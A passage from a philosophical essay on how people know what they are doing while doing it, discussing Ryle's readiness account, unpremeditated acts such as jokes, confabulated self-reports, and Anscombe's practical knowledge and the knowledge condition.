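# Knowing what one is doing while doing it, and being surprised by one's own unpremeditated acts

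## Which of our acts we understand while doing them

In philosophy, self-knowledge usually means knowing what one is feeling, thinking, wanting or believing, but it also includes knowing what one is doing. Someone adding up a column of figures can say immediately what they are doing, without first watching themselves do it. Yet the same person may make a joke over dinner and discover what they have said at about the same time as everyone else at the table. Philosophers have long disagreed about where the immediate knowledge comes from, and any answer has to allow for acts like the joke.

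In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) compares the two cases. In one, a man pursues an argument that is new to him. The conclusion may astonish him, but he is not astonished to have reached one, since he was trying to. If someone had interrupted to ask what he was doing, or why he was taking one line of argument rather than another, he could have answered. Ryle describes him as *alive to what he is doing*.

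In the other case, a man surprises himself with a sudden witty remark. Ryle says the man would not claim afterwards that he had known what he was up to, or even that he had been trying to be funny. The same goes for other *unpremeditated acts*, which people do on the spur of the moment, without being prepared for them. Such an act may be exactly the right one, but the agent does not know how he came to perform it. Ryle adds that the man's unpreparedness and his ignorance are "the same thing, differently expressed", and that neither causes the other. This last claim is theoretical, and a reader can accept both cases without it.

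An act that surprises the person doing it can still be intelligent. Before the joke, Ryle describes a man doing a crossword who looks at an anagram, gets the answer after a pause, and denies having taken any steps he could name. He may say that he was thinking about a different part of the puzzle. But his answer is right, and he may do this several times before he finishes, so luck is a poor explanation. Ryle counts this as an intelligent operation. The solver does have one advantage over the joker, because he had sat down to do a crossword and so was at least looking for an answer.

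Following an argument also takes much longer than making a quip. Ryle uses *serial operation* for a task with successive steps, such as whistling a tune, uttering a sentence or working through a proof. He explains people's awareness of such tasks as they do them mainly in terms of *readiness* to take the next step and to say what they are doing if asked.

### Self-revealing consciousness and the inner look

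Ryle used these cases against a view that he called the official doctrine and traced chiefly to Descartes. On this view, each person has two ways of knowing their own mind that are unavailable to anyone else. One is consciousness, which is supposed to be constant and effortless: people know of their mental acts simply because the acts occur, much as phosphorescent sea-water is visible by its own light. The other is introspection, a deliberate inner look that people take only occasionally, when they want to find something out. John Locke wrote in 1689 that this faculty was so like the senses that it could fairly be called "internal Sense". Bolder holders of the doctrine thought that neither consciousness nor introspection could be mistaken.

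The philosopher Daniel Dennett points out in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* that Ryle's book has no footnotes and names no living opponent; Freud is the only twentieth-century figure in it. But Descartes did hold something close to the view Ryle describes. The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that an infant in the womb has the power of thought without being aware of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Seventeenth-Century Theories of Consciousness* (2010), Descartes replied that we cannot have a thought without being aware of it at that moment, and that the infant is aware of its thoughts but forgets them. He also denied that this awareness requires a second thought directed at the first. Scholars still dispute whether he had one notion of consciousness or several. So Ryle's portrait matches Descartes's claim that we are aware of all our thoughts, but it fits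 him less well if it is taken to include a spectator inside the head.

Several of Ryle's objections appeal to ordinary mistakes that could not happen if consciousness were as the doctrine describes it. People misjudge their own motives, and they deny in good faith that they are irritated when they plainly are. They may notice a clock's ticking only when it stops.

Another objection is that this view leads to a regress. Suppose we are always conscious of drawing a conclusion when we draw one. If we are also conscious of that consciousness, and so on, every thought involves endless layers of consciousness. If we are not, some element of the mind is not conscious, and consciousness can no longer define the mental. Descartes's remark that awareness is not a separate thought seems to be a way of preventing the second layer, though it leaves unclear how a thought could contain knowledge of itself.

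Ryle argues that introspection would require attending to two things at once, the task and one's doing of it, and that there must be some limit to how far attention can divide. He also borrows David Hume's point that nobody can coolly inspect their own panic, since a person who is cool is not panicking. A fit of laughter is no easier to study while it lasts. A person can examine such states only by *retrospection*, recalling what they have just done, felt or thought.

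Taken alone, the surprising joke is a weaker objection to the doctrine than it may seem. A defender can say that the man was aware of the remark as it occurred to him, and that whatever produced it was not a thought of his, so he had nothing there to be aware of. But then the clever part of the act, coming up with the words, falls outside his mind altogether, and when we call a remark witty we normally give the credit to the person who made it.

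Ryle replaces the doctrine with the claim that knowledge of oneself differs from knowledge of other people only in degree. I learn that I am lazy, or that I understood the lecture, by much the same tests as I would apply to you. I have more material to go on, because I am always there when I make my excuses and I hear what I say to myself silently. But I am a bad judge of how I compare with others, because I am both examiner and candidate. Ryle extends this to acts in progress. A speaker keeps track of a sentence more easily than the listener does and is less often surprised by it, but the listener also remembers how it began and half expects what is coming. A wife follows turns in her husband's conversation that puzzled her when they were engaged.

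None of this commits Ryle to denying that people have an inner life, though readers often call him a behaviourist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* disputes the label, since he accepted that dreams and silent soliloquies are private and that people can usually give a correct account of what they do and feel. But he denied that this ability depends on a self-luminous consciousness.

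Most philosophers have accepted only part of Ryle's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026), few if any philosophers now think that people are infallible about all their mental states, or that they know every state they are in. Most still think that self-knowledge is especially secure, and that people get some of it by a method available only to themselves. Only a minority see nothing special in it, as Ryle more or less did.

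### Four questions about one act

Part of the trouble is that "he knew what he was doing" can mean several things. About any act, the person doing it might ask:

- **What am I doing?**
- **What am I doing it for?** This asks for an aim, something the act is meant to bring about.
- **What led me to do it?** This asks for what set the act going: a remark, a mood, a habit, an old fear. It need not have been anything the agent would offer as a reason.
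- **By what process did it come about?** This asks how the words or movements got produced, including any searching and discarding that went on along the way.

Ryle has an example that separates the questions, although he does not list them like this. A man knows that he is whistling "Tipperary" but may not know that he is doing it to seem calmer than he feels. Or he may know that he is feigning calm but not that the trembling he wants to hide comes from a guilty conscience. Or he may know that he has a guilty conscience but not which particular repression is behind it. In each case he can answer one question but not the next, so it is no use asking simply whether he knows what he is doing.

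In the example, "whistling 'Tipperary'" and "putting on a show of calm" are both true answers to "what is he doing?", although he is not doing two things side by side. Each is a *description of an act*, and a person may know an act under one description and not under another. Ryle later used the case of a statesman who ends a war by signing the seven letters of his surname on a peace treaty. Learning the aim of an act often means learning a new description of it, so the line between the what and the what-for is less sharp than the list suggests.

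Ryle has much less to offer on the process by which an act comes about. Dennett observes that Ryle's questions concern what people do, and that he was not interested in how brains make it possible. Dennett compares this to knowing everything worth knowing about bank balances while having no idea how a bank's machinery keeps track of them. By the same reasoning, a person who cannot say how an act came about may still know perfectly well what the act is. Dennett doubts that the separation holds as well for minds, because brains are so much more complicated than banks. Even so, the question of process has to be treated separately, since someone can be ignorant of the process and still have a good grasp of everything else.

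### A bill and a pun

Suppose Mara is checking a restaurant bill aloud for her friends. "Seven pounds for the soup, plus forty-two for two soles, is forty-nine." Then, without thinking, she adds, "Forty-two pounds for two soles. I'd have sold mine for less." The others groan. It takes her a second to notice the pun on "soul", and then she laughs too. "Forty-nine," she goes on, "plus twenty-six for the wine is seventy-five, plus six for two coffees is eighty-one." The printed total is £88 because the restaurant has charged them for the soup twice.

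Mara knew throughout that she was adding up the bill. If the waiter had interrupted her at the soles, she could have told him what she was doing and that the wine came next. She was surprised by the overcharge but not by arriving at a total. She did not find out what she was doing by listening to her own voice. Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote on intention in the decade after Ryle's book, called this *knowledge without observation*, meaning knowledge of one's own act that does not rest on watching it or on evidence. Her related term *practical knowledge* covers the knowledge that is part of intending an act and helps make the act what it is.

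Mara also knows she did the adding to avoid paying too much. What led her to do it is less certain. She might say that she always checks, but perhaps she checked because a friend had muttered about the prices a minute earlier, and on other evenings she pays without looking.

Her understanding of the process has even more gaps. She can list the steps from soup to coffee, and she can justify the last one by saying that the items come to £81 but the bill is for £88, so something is wrong. That step is an *inference*, a conclusion drawn from premises. But if asked how she got from seven and forty-two to forty-nine, she will probably say that it just came to her. She can't explain every part of even an act that she understands about as well as anyone understands anything.

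When she makes the pun, she lacks most of the answers. While speaking, she might have said that she was grumbling about the price of fish, and perhaps she did know her act under that description, but not under the description "making a pun". If the pun really took her unawares, she wasn't making it for any purpose. She can say more or less what led to it: "sole" sounds like "soul", and people speak of selling their souls. But one thought followed another because of a sound, without premises or a conclusion, and her friends can work this out just as quickly from the same evidence. She cannot tell whether the two meanings were connected in her head before she spoke or whether the second sentence came to her ready-made.

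A friend reading over Mara's shoulder could also have said that she was adding up the bill and that the wine came next, but the friend would have had to look and listen, and Mara did not. This counts against reading the example as support for Ryle's view that the difference between self and others is one of degree. Mara has almost no such advantage with the pun, because she and her friends hear it together.

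This affects how far to trust a *self-report*, which is anything an agent says about its own acts, reasons or mental processes. Suppose someone asks Mara about the evening a week later, and she says, "I was checking the bill, because I never trust that place, and I made a joke to cheer everyone up." She knew at the time that she was checking the bill. She may really distrust the restaurant, but that may not be why she started adding. The joke had no aim, so if she sincerely believes she made it to cheer everyone up, she is *confabulating*, which means giving a false explanation of her own act without being aware that she has made it up. She says all of this in the same tone, and a listener who confirms that she was checking the bill has learned very little about why she made the joke.

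## Knowing what one is doing as readiness for the next step

If people do not find out what they are doing by watching themselves, Ryle needs another explanation of how they can so easily say what they are doing. He begins with two senses of the word "expect". When we say that someone expected an event, we sometimes mean that at a certain moment they considered whether it would happen and concluded that it would, so it makes sense to ask exactly when they made the forecast. At other times we mean only that they were ready for the event, whether or not they had ever forecast it.

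Ryle's example of readiness is a gardener who expects rain. All afternoon he leaves the watering-can in the shed, keeps his coat within reach and beds out more seedlings. He need not tell himself even once that it is going to rain. Someone may object that he must have been thinking about rain the whole time, or he would have fetched the can. Ryle asks the objector when the gardener told himself that rain was coming, and whether he still expected it in between. He plainly did, so his expecting rain cannot consist of making forecasts. If he does mutter about the weather now and then, it is because he has been expecting rain all along, which is also why he keeps his coat handy.

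Similarly, a person humming one phrase of a tune is ready to begin the next, and if somebody interrupts, he is ready to say how he would have gone on. Ryle counts both kinds of readiness as parts of being alive to what one is doing. The hummer could also name the tune, but he seldom does, and he would lose his concentration if he kept doing it.

Keeping one's place also means not having forgotten what came before. Halfway through a sentence, a speaker still bears in mind how it began, though nobody could silently recite the previous seventeen words between saying the eighteenth and the nineteenth. Ryle concludes that bearing something in mind differs from recalling it and makes recalling it possible. He applies the same account to lectures, courses of lectures and, more loosely, a year's work.

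People are also ready for things that never happen. A careful driver who has not foreseen that a donkey will bolt out of a side street is still prepared for it, and this shows in how he handles the car on an empty road. Ryle notes that the driver might also have thought of the donkey without being ready for it.

None of this yet explains why someone who is ready to act should also be ready to say what they are doing. Ryle's explanation starts with adults instructing a child as it tries to do something. The child gradually learns to give itself the instructions. Ryle compares the result to a football referee, whose job is to give rulings, not to inform the press. But a referee who knows what to rule also knows what has happened, so he only has to change his tone of voice to tell a journalist who asks. Similarly, a girl who can tell herself "now carry the two" can tell her teacher that she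 is carrying the two. Ryle adds that where people cannot coach themselves, as in inventing jokes, they cannot tell anyone much about what they are doing either.

Ryle offers no evidence that children learn in this way, and one of his own examples separates the two abilities. A boy who can only just manage a simple sum keeps his place in it and is not surprised to reach an answer, but he probably cannot yet state precisely what he is doing or why he takes each step. Ryle treats the boy's knowledge as the most primitive grade of a kind that extends up to an examiner's. One could also describe the boy as ready to continue the sum but not to explain it.

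### Why keeping track is not a second task

Ryle argues that self-monitoring cannot be the general explanation of how the hummer keeps his place. Suppose that a person can knowingly carry out a task with successive steps only by also performing a second task of monitoring it. Monitoring a tune from beginning to end has successive steps too, since the person has to remember what has gone by and be ready for what is coming. So they can monitor the tune knowingly only if they also monitor the monitoring, and so on without end. Nobody does infinitely many things in order to hum a tune, so at some level people must be able to keep their place without a further act of monitoring. If they can do that at any level, they could equally do it when humming the tune itself.

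The same argument applies to plans. A cook who consults a recipe must still know which line to look for, what to do between looks, and whether the contents of the pan match the instructions. She cannot need another recipe for each of these. The philosopher Hertzberg (2023) makes the same point in *Acting automatically*, where he notes that the instructions for a flat-pack bed are useless to someone who does not already know how to use a screwdriver.

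People who insist that they knew what they were doing sometimes say that it must have "dawned on" them at the time. Ryle replies that they don't usually remember any such dawning. If there was one, they would have to say how they knew about it, and whether it had dawned on them that it was dawning on them.

The regress starts only if the person must also do the monitoring knowingly. A thermostat tracks a room's temperature, and nothing has to track the thermostat. If some process in the brain tracked the hummer's progress in a similar way, there would be no regress. Ryle could accept such a process, as long as nobody equated it with the hummer's knowledge of what he is doing. Hertzberg, however, calls it arbitrary to suppose that unnoticed thoughts guide a skilled performance, since nobody experiences them and logic does not require them. But researchers can have evidence for a process that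 nobody experiences, for instance from the mistakes people make and the time they take.

The regress also does not show that there are no conscious acts of knowing, although Ryle held this too by 1949. Longworth (2025), in *Gilbert Ryle as a Fidgetty Cook Wilsonian*, traces how he came to that position. John Cook Wilson, an Oxford philosopher of the previous generation, had taught that to know a fact is to have a capacity, which one exercises in a conscious act of apprehending the fact. As late as 1945, Ryle wrote that an intelligent reasoner "is knowing" the rules of inference while reasoning. In *The Concept of Mind* he still treated knowledge as a capacity but no longer accepted that there was such an act. On this view, a person who knows something is simply able to do many different things. Longworth does not find the book's reasons for rejecting the act compelling. If he is right, someone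 could accept everything Ryle says about the gardener and still think that the hummer is sometimes consciously aware that he is humming.

### Being unprepared and not knowing

This account helps explain why Ryle thought that being unprepared for one's own joke and not knowing what one was doing were a single fact "differently expressed". If knowing what one is doing consists in being prepared, then an unprepared person does not know what he is doing, just as a man without a wife is not a husband.

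The claim therefore depends on the rest of the account. It also requires "prepared" to mean the same thing throughout, which is hard to maintain when the boy with the sum is prepared to take the next step but not to explain it. Ryle can accept such mixed cases because he distinguishes simple dispositions, such as the brittleness of glass, which shows itself in nearly the same way every time, from complex ones, such as the pride of Jane Austen's heroine, which Austen had to show in many different words, actions and feelings. Being alive to what one is doing is a complex disposition, and a person may have some parts of it without the rest. But then "did he know what he was doing?" will sometimes have no plain answer, and an opponent can look for people who are fully prepared in one respect and still seem not to know.

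### The absent-minded driver

A man arrives at work and remembers nothing of the drive. He must have stopped at the red lights and slowed for each bend, so he was apparently ready for every step, yet he says he was not aware of driving. Osborn and Blackmore (2006, *Toward a Science of Consciousness*) used a questionnaire to collect accounts of such journeys and found that they happen mostly to experienced drivers on familiar routes. The drivers may say they were conscious of music or a conversation instead. If they are describing the journey correctly, a person can be ready for each step without being aware of what he is doing.

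Ryle might try to answer with his distinction between habit and skill. People acquire habits by drill, which makes each performance a copy of the one before, and skills by training, which also develops their judgment, so that they go on learning from each performance. Someone strolling along a pavement does not mind his steps, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, in a high wind, tests his footing, is ready for emergencies and tends not to repeat his mistakes. Ryle says that people who do something from sheer force of habit may be quite unaware afterwards that they did it. Perhaps, then, the driver was acting from habit and was never ready in the relevant sense.

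This is not a good answer, because the traffic is different every morning. A driver who merely repeated yesterday's movements would soon hit something.

Hertzberg thinks the distinction between skilled and habitual acts is itself faulty, because people use "automatically" in two nearly opposite ways. Sometimes they use it to explain a blunder, as when a man drops his briefcase in the rubbish bin and carries the rubbish bag to work. But they also use it to explain a success, as when a friend drives through London traffic while deep in conversation about Kant's categories and says he finds his way automatically. The friend drives well enough not to need to think about it. According to Hertzberg, Ryle moves from saying that a person does not need to take care, which is praise, to saying that the person does not take care, which is a criticism. Without that move, Hertzberg sees no clear line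 between skilled and habitual acts, since nearly everything people do has an automatic side.

Ryle's account of readiness may survive this criticism better than his account of habit does. The man with the rubbish bag is ready for the next step of his morning routine, but he is wrong about which step he has just taken. He would be surprised if he looked down, and if a neighbour asked what he was carrying, he would say his briefcase. The London driver would not be surprised by anything he was doing, and if his passenger broke off to ask, he could say at once that he was driving to the station. So the readiness account separates the two cases correctly, although both men act "automatically".

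The driver who remembers nothing may have been much like the London driver. He cannot describe the journey now, but he might have been able to while he was driving. Osborn and Blackmore ask whether "skilled action without consciousness" is the right interpretation, and they quote Dennett's view that there are no fixed facts about the stream of consciousness independent of particular probes. Asking the driver about the journey while he is driving is a different probe from asking him after he has parked.

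But a question at the third bend might also make him notice the road. Ryle requires that the person be able to answer without research. If the driver has to glance at the road before he can say what he is doing, he did not already know. A passenger would find it very hard to tell whether he had known or had just found out.

Ryle's best reply is that the driver could know his act under one description without knowing it under another. He probably knew throughout that he was driving to work, but he may not have known that he was taking the bend by the church, although he was ready to steer round it. Ryle says that being able to answer questions is only one part of paying heed to a task, since a careful driver also has fewer accidents, and that people can pay more or less heed. On this reply, the driver was paying heed to the journey but only a little to its details.

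This reply must rest on how the man was driving at the time, not on his being a good driver in general. Turman (2021) points out in *Thinking What One is Doing* that a man may drive carefully today although he is usually careless. Calling his driving careful describes how he is driving now. It explains why he is checking his blind spot and lets us predict that he will check it again before he changes lanes. So the question is whether the absent-minded man would have braked for a donkey that morning. If his daydream had left him too slow to brake in time, years of competent driving would not make him ready.

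The philosopher and psychologist U. T. Place, who had heard Ryle lecture at Oxford, did not think that any reply of this sort could succeed. In the introduction to *Collected Papers on Brain, Mind and Consciousness*, Place (1969) recalls that he wanted to fill a gap in Ryle's theory without bringing back Descartes's separate mind. He accepted that many mental concepts could be explained by what people are disposed to do, but he thought that paying attention, having a sensation and forming a mental image were processes inside a person, which he identified with processes in the brain. If he is right, two drivers could be equally ready for every bend while only one was attending to the road.

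Ryle had noticed part of this difficulty. One can order somebody to pay attention, but it makes no sense to order them to be likely to do something, and reading attentively can be more tiring than reading inattentively. So he did not treat attention as a mere disposition. He argued that when we say "he is driving carefully", we partly report what is happening and partly describe what the driver would do if something else happened. Similarly, we mean more by "the bird is migrating" than by "the bird is flying south", but we are not reporting a second activity. Yet for Ryle only the driving has to be happening, done in a certain frame of mind. Place's objection still has some force, because Ryle never makes very clear what this frame of mind adds beyond the facts about what the driver would do.

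### Foreseeing one's own tic

Someone with a tic may feel it coming and put down their cup to avoid spilling the tea. They are prepared for the movement, are not surprised by it, and can say exactly what is about to happen. Yet they seem to know about the jerk of the head in roughly the way the gardener knows about the rain. The same may be true of a man who knows he will shout at his brother if anyone mentions their father's will.

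Ryle accepts that people can observe their own automatic behaviour. He says he can run upstairs two steps at a time from habit, notice that he is doing so and even consider how he does it, and the action is still automatic. So on his view, a person who sees an act coming and can report it does not necessarily know what they are doing.

He can reply that the gardener is ready *for* the rain, whereas the hummer is ready *to* hum the next phrase. The person with the tic is ready for the jerk and ready to put down the cup, but not ready to perform the jerk more carefully, adapt it to the circumstances or improve on it next time. Ryle thinks people can do such things when they have their minds on what they are doing. Hertzberg cites a related suggestion by Stina Bäckström and Martin Gustafsson, who read Ryle as saying that an act is an exercise of skill only if it makes sense to ask how the person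 learned it. We can ask a clown where he learned to trip like that, but we would not ask this about a tic.

The reply works less well for the angry brother. He learned to talk, he chooses his insults to hurt, and he may get better at it with each Christmas quarrel. While he is shouting, he has his next sentence ready. Ryle could say that the brother is aware of each insult as he delivers it, but foresaw the quarrel as a whole only as one foresees bad weather. That seems right, but it relies on a difference between predicting that one will shout and intending to shout, which Ryle has not explained. His example of the gardener does not help much, because the gardener does not cause the rain. Anscombe centred her own account on intention.

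### The speaker, the listener and the spouse

Ryle extends this readiness to other people's acts by comparing speakers with listeners. Following a lecture is a task with successive steps, and the listener keeps track of where she is in it much as the lecturer does. He intends to say fairly specific things, while she can anticipate only the general topic, but Ryle thinks this is only a difference of degree. Colleagues need fewer explanations from one another than their new pupils do because they are closer to the speaker's position.

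Ryle finds the same gradual change in a classroom. One boy works out a sum, another checks his own result, a third looks for where he went wrong, and a fourth explains somebody else's mistake. The teacher and the examiner come next. Ryle can find no point in the series where a boy stops having special inner knowledge of his own work and starts judging work from the outside.

Suppose a husband is telling his guests how he once missed a ferry. His wife has heard the story so often that she could supply every sentence. He has forgotten the part about the suitcase and is surprised when it comes back to him. If knowing what someone is doing only meant being ready for what comes next, she would know what he is doing better than he does.

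Ryle would agree that she may know better than he does *why* he is telling the story. Perhaps he brings up the ferry whenever the conversation turns to money, and only she has noticed. To explain how his knowledge of the telling itself differs from hers, a defender of Ryle can use the distinction that helped with the tic. She is ready to hear the next sentence, whereas he is ready to say it. If he gives the story a new ending tonight, her prediction will be wrong, but he won't have made a mistake.

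This reply saves the readiness account but weakens the claim that speakers and listeners differ only in degree. Ryle wanted to show that a speaker has no access to special facts that a listener could never learn, and the example of the well-informed wife supports him. But it does not follow that she and her husband know what he is doing in the same way. She learned how the story goes by hearing it many times, whereas he, like Mara adding up the bill, never had to listen to himself to know what he was doing. She could predict him more and more accurately without getting any closer to knowing his acts in the way he does.

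### A ready answer that is false

Suppose a manager turns down a job applicant. When a colleague asks why, he replies at once, and sincerely, that she had too little experience. But last week he hired a man with even less, and he would have rejected this applicant however much experience she had, because she reminded him of an old rival. He was ready to answer without looking for evidence, but his answer was false. Psychologists have produced similar mistakes in experiments.

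On Ryle's account, the manager did not *know* why he rejected her, because to know something is to be equipped to get it right. Ryle compares "know" with words such as "cure" and "win". A doctor may boast that he has cured a patient who is getting worse, but he has not cured the patient. Likewise, the manager can claim to know his reason and be wrong.

Ryle would also not judge the manager by his answer alone. He describes a skater who keeps insisting that the ice will bear, but stays near the edge, calls his children away from the middle and keeps an eye on the life-belts. His behaviour shows that he doubts this, whatever he tells other people or himself. In the same way, the man hired last week is evidence against the manager's explanation.

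Ryle also thinks that a person who says "I'm bored" in a bored voice is usually expressing boredom, not reporting it, so it would be out of place to ask how they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he did not count this immunity from challenge as a special kind of knowledge. The speaker may not be claiming to know anything, just as a man who is not a quack doctor need not be a good doctor, since he may not be a doctor at all. The immunity would not cover the manager in any case, because he was explaining a decision, and his colleague could properly ask how he knew.

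Ryle can deal with the manager, but only by requiring that the answer be correct as well as ready. His comparison with the referee gives some reason to expect correct answers about the steps of a task. The girl who says that she is carrying the two is repeating an instruction she was following, and if she had it wrong, her sum would probably have come out wrong too. The manager, however, had not been following the rule "reject people with too little experience". He first thought of it when his colleague asked him, and he would have made the same decision without it. Since both can answer immediately, we have to know how the girl did her sum and how the manager made his choice to find out which of them is right.

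## Knowing what one is doing by intending it

A man who says of his brother before Christmas, "I'm going to shout at him," may be predicting that he will shout or expressing an intention to. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, looks for the difference in how the speaker would justify the remark. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, illustrates her point with a student who says, "I am going to fail this exam." If he is making a prediction, he will support it with evidence, such as his having failed all the others. If he is expressing an intention, he will say why failing appeals to him, perhaps because it will annoy his parents. Similarly, the man could support a prediction by saying "I always do when Dad's will comes up" and an intention by saying "He deserves it."

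### The question "Why?"

Anscombe defines an intentional act as one to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks separates this sense from two others. If we ask why someone thinks the cafeteria is serving chips, we want evidence, and if we ask why the lights went out, we want a cause. If we ask why a man walked out of a lecture, we usually want his reason, for instance that he needed coffee, and this is the sense Anscombe has in mind. She explains it by looking at how people reject the question, rather than by defining it as a request for the agent's reason for acting, because anyone puzzled by "intentional" will be just as puzzled by "reason for acting".

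Suppose a visitor leans against a wall and somebody asks, "Why are you ringing that bell?" He answers, "I did not know I was doing that." He is ringing the bell, but not intentionally, because he rejects the question "Why?" by saying he did not know he was ringing it.

People can also refuse the question because a movement was involuntary, like the jerk of the body that sometimes comes as one falls asleep. They know without looking that they jerked, but they don't know the cause in the same way. In other cases they do. Someone who knocks a cup off the table may be able to say immediately that a noise startled him. Anscombe calls such a cause a *mental cause* and distinguishes it from a reason for acting, since he was not trying to achieve anything by knocking the cup over.

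"For no particular reason" is an answer to the question rather than a refusal of it, just as "none" is an answer when someone is asked how much money they have on them. Her definition can therefore include doodling and much of what people do on impulse.

Speaks finds that these tests count some unintentional movements as intentional. A dizzy man may know without looking that he is falling and that dizziness is the cause, yet he isn't falling intentionally. Such knowledge is therefore not enough to make an act intentional, though every intentional act might still require it.

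### The man at the pump

Anscombe's main example is a man who is pumping drinking water into the cistern of a house. Someone has put a slow poison in the source and told him about it. The leaders of a murderous regime live in the house, and the man hopes that better people will take power when they die. He moves his arm up and down to work the pump, works the pump to refill the cistern, and refills the cistern to poison the inhabitants, so each description of what he is doing explains the one before it. Anscombe treats this as one act, intentional under all four descriptions.

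Other descriptions of what he is doing are just as true. His moving arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and from one spot the shadow looks like a face. If he hasn't noticed, he will refuse the question "Why are you making that face?" If he has noticed but doesn't care, he knows about the shadow only as a bystander might. The pump also clicks, and he makes it click in a funny rhythm for fun. He is therefore beating out the rhythm intentionally, although it doesn't help with the poisoning.

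A different man at the same pump also knows about the poison but says he was only doing his job. Anscombe does not think his word settles whether he intends to poison the inhabitants. We might tell him that the poison is old and won't work. If he wants the inhabitants dead, he will be annoyed or look for something stronger, but he has no reason to mind if he is only earning his wages. She admits that such tests can fail, since a clever poisoner could hide his disappointment.

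### Opening a window and painting a wall

Anscombe's first example of knowledge without observation is the position of our limbs. A man usually knows that his knee is bent without relying on a sensation such as a tingle. She then extends the idea to acts that reach beyond the body. If I am opening a window and someone asks what I am doing, I can say "opening the window" without first checking what my body is bringing about. But if the open window also throws a spot of light onto the far wall, I have to see the spot, or hear about it, before I know that I am making it.

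She raises an obvious difficulty herself. If a man is intentionally painting a wall yellow, can he know without looking that the wall is turning yellow? Somebody may have filled the tin with white paint.

Anscombe denies that the painter knows without observation only what he intends, or how he is moving his arm, and has to find out by observation what is happening to the wall. "I do what happens", she writes, meaning that the painting he knows about is the same event that a neighbour can watch through the window. She also denies that people know their bodily movements best and work out from these what else they are doing. In one of her examples, someone learns to keep a distant object level by working a handle. With practice they can say exactly what they are doing to the object, though they could hardly describe what their arm is doing.

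This makes the case of the yellow wall harder to explain. If the man's knowledge covers the wall itself, and he does not get it by looking, he must get it some other way.

### "The cause of what it understands"

Anscombe answers that modern philosophers have thought of knowledge only as something that copies the facts. To show what they have missed, she describes a man going round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If both lists include butter but the man has bought margarine, the detective's mistake is in his record, while the shopper's is in what he bought, and it would be absurd for the shopper to correct it by changing his list. Anscombe compares the agent's knowledge to the shopper's list. The husband's knowledge of what he is doing as he tells the story of the missed ferry is like that list, while his wife's, however well she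 knows the story, is like the detective's.

She calls the agent's knowledge practical, and borrows Thomas Aquinas's formula that it is "the cause of what it understands". Aquinas used the formula mainly to explain how God knows the world. In his account, created things exist because God knows them, so God does not learn about them by inspecting them.

It isn't obvious how this could be true of a man with a paintbrush. Schwenkler, in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* (2015), distinguishes two ways an agent's knowledge might be a cause. He imagines Vashti cracking an egg to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Someone starting an omelette for lunch could make the same movements. Vashti is making a soufflé partly because that is how she understands what she is doing, just as chalk marks are a sentence only because they mean something. In Aristotle's terms, her knowledge is the *formal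 cause* of the act, meaning that it makes the act the kind of thing it is.

Schwenkler adds that practical knowledge must also guide what the agent does, because understanding alone is not enough. Wittgenstein imagined leaves blowing about in the wind and saying to themselves, "Now I'll go this way, now I'll go that way." The leaves would not be steering, however well they understood their route. If the shopper notices that he has picked up margarine, he puts it back and reaches for the butter. But a man who had picked up a packet just to see what it was would only change his mind about what he was holding.

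This kind of guidance is close to Ryle's readiness, but it accounts for the difference between intending and predicting, which Ryle left out. When events don't match my prediction, I change the prediction, but when they don't match my intention, I usually change what I am doing.

Anscombe is less clear about what an agent knows when the act goes wrong. Suppose she tries to write "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut, and the chalk leaves no mark. She says her knowledge would have been the same, then remarks that it would be a strange sort of knowledge, since what she supposedly knew was not the case. She also quotes a saying she credits to Theophrastus, a pupil of Aristotle: "the mistake is in the performance, not in the judgment". Schwenkler replies that the judgment is also false. The chalk may be the reason she isn't writing anything, but she still does not know that she is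 writing. He thinks Anscombe would have agreed, because she says elsewhere that a man who claims to be refilling a cistern is not telling the truth if the water is running out through a hole in the pipe.

### Must an agent always know?

Anscombe's view commits her to a strict claim, which philosophers call the knowledge condition:

*If S is intentionally doing A, then S knows that S is doing A.*

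"A" has to stand for the same description both times. If the man at the pump is intentionally poisoning someone, he must know that he is poisoning someone, and knowing that he is moving his arm is not enough. The condition also concerns what S is doing now, not what S will turn out to have done. Piñeros Glasscock, in *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity* (2020), uses a stronger version, on which S must also know that S is doing A intentionally.

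He sets out the best recent argument for the condition before attacking it. If Ann is intentionally walking to the shop, she must think of her steps as taking her there, and she must know how to get there, or her arrival would be an accident. So she has a true belief that she is walking to the shop, and her own plan and skill ensure that it isn't true by accident, which makes it look very much like knowledge.

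### Ten carbon copies and one cistern

Donald Davidson, whose causal theory of action became the main rival to Anscombe's, gave the best-known counterexample. A man wants to make ten legible carbon copies, so he presses hard as he writes. He has no confidence that the marks are reaching the bottom sheet. But if they are, Davidson says, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it.

Michael Thompson replied that people can be doing things that they never finish. A woman may be crossing the road even if a bus is about to hit her. Someone making carbon copies ordinarily presses hard, looks through the stack, takes out the good copies and starts again on the rest. He may need five attempts, but from the first faint line he is making ten copies, and he knows it. Davidson's man fits this pattern unless he is allowed only one attempt, in which case, Thompson says, he is like someone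 buying a lottery ticket. Will Small agrees that a man with only one attempt can only aspire to make ten copies, much as an unfit runner might aspire to a four-minute mile.

Thompson is right about the ordinary copier, but even an unfinished act needs the right conditions. Kevin Falvey gives the example of someone who puts a kettle on the stove and says "I'm making tea", then learns that the stove is broken. They were trying to make tea but weren't making it. If the stove has to work for me to be making tea, I may need to know that it works in order to know what I am doing.

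Schwenkler applies this point to the cistern. Suppose there are two identical pumps, one connected to the party leaders' house and the other to a different house, and the man happens to have noticed only the first. He means to refill the leaders' cistern, is doing so, and would change pumps if he discovered a mistake. Schwenkler says that the man is refilling it intentionally but does not know that he is, since he could so easily have started on the other pump. If nine pumps out of ten led to the leaders' house, he might know. A defender of the condition can object that luck in choosing the pump also makes the act less intentional. Schwenkler finds this unintuitive but does not argue against it at length.

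Schwenkler also gives the man a gauge that shows the level of poison in the cistern. The man knows that he is poisoning the water because he watches the level rise, and he will use this knowledge to keep the poisoning on course. So Schwenkler concludes that knowledge can be practical, in the sense of guiding the act, without being independent of perception. He thinks Anscombe treated these two features as one because she modelled human agents too closely on God, who knows what he is doing without having to observe it.

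### A batter who fails most of the time

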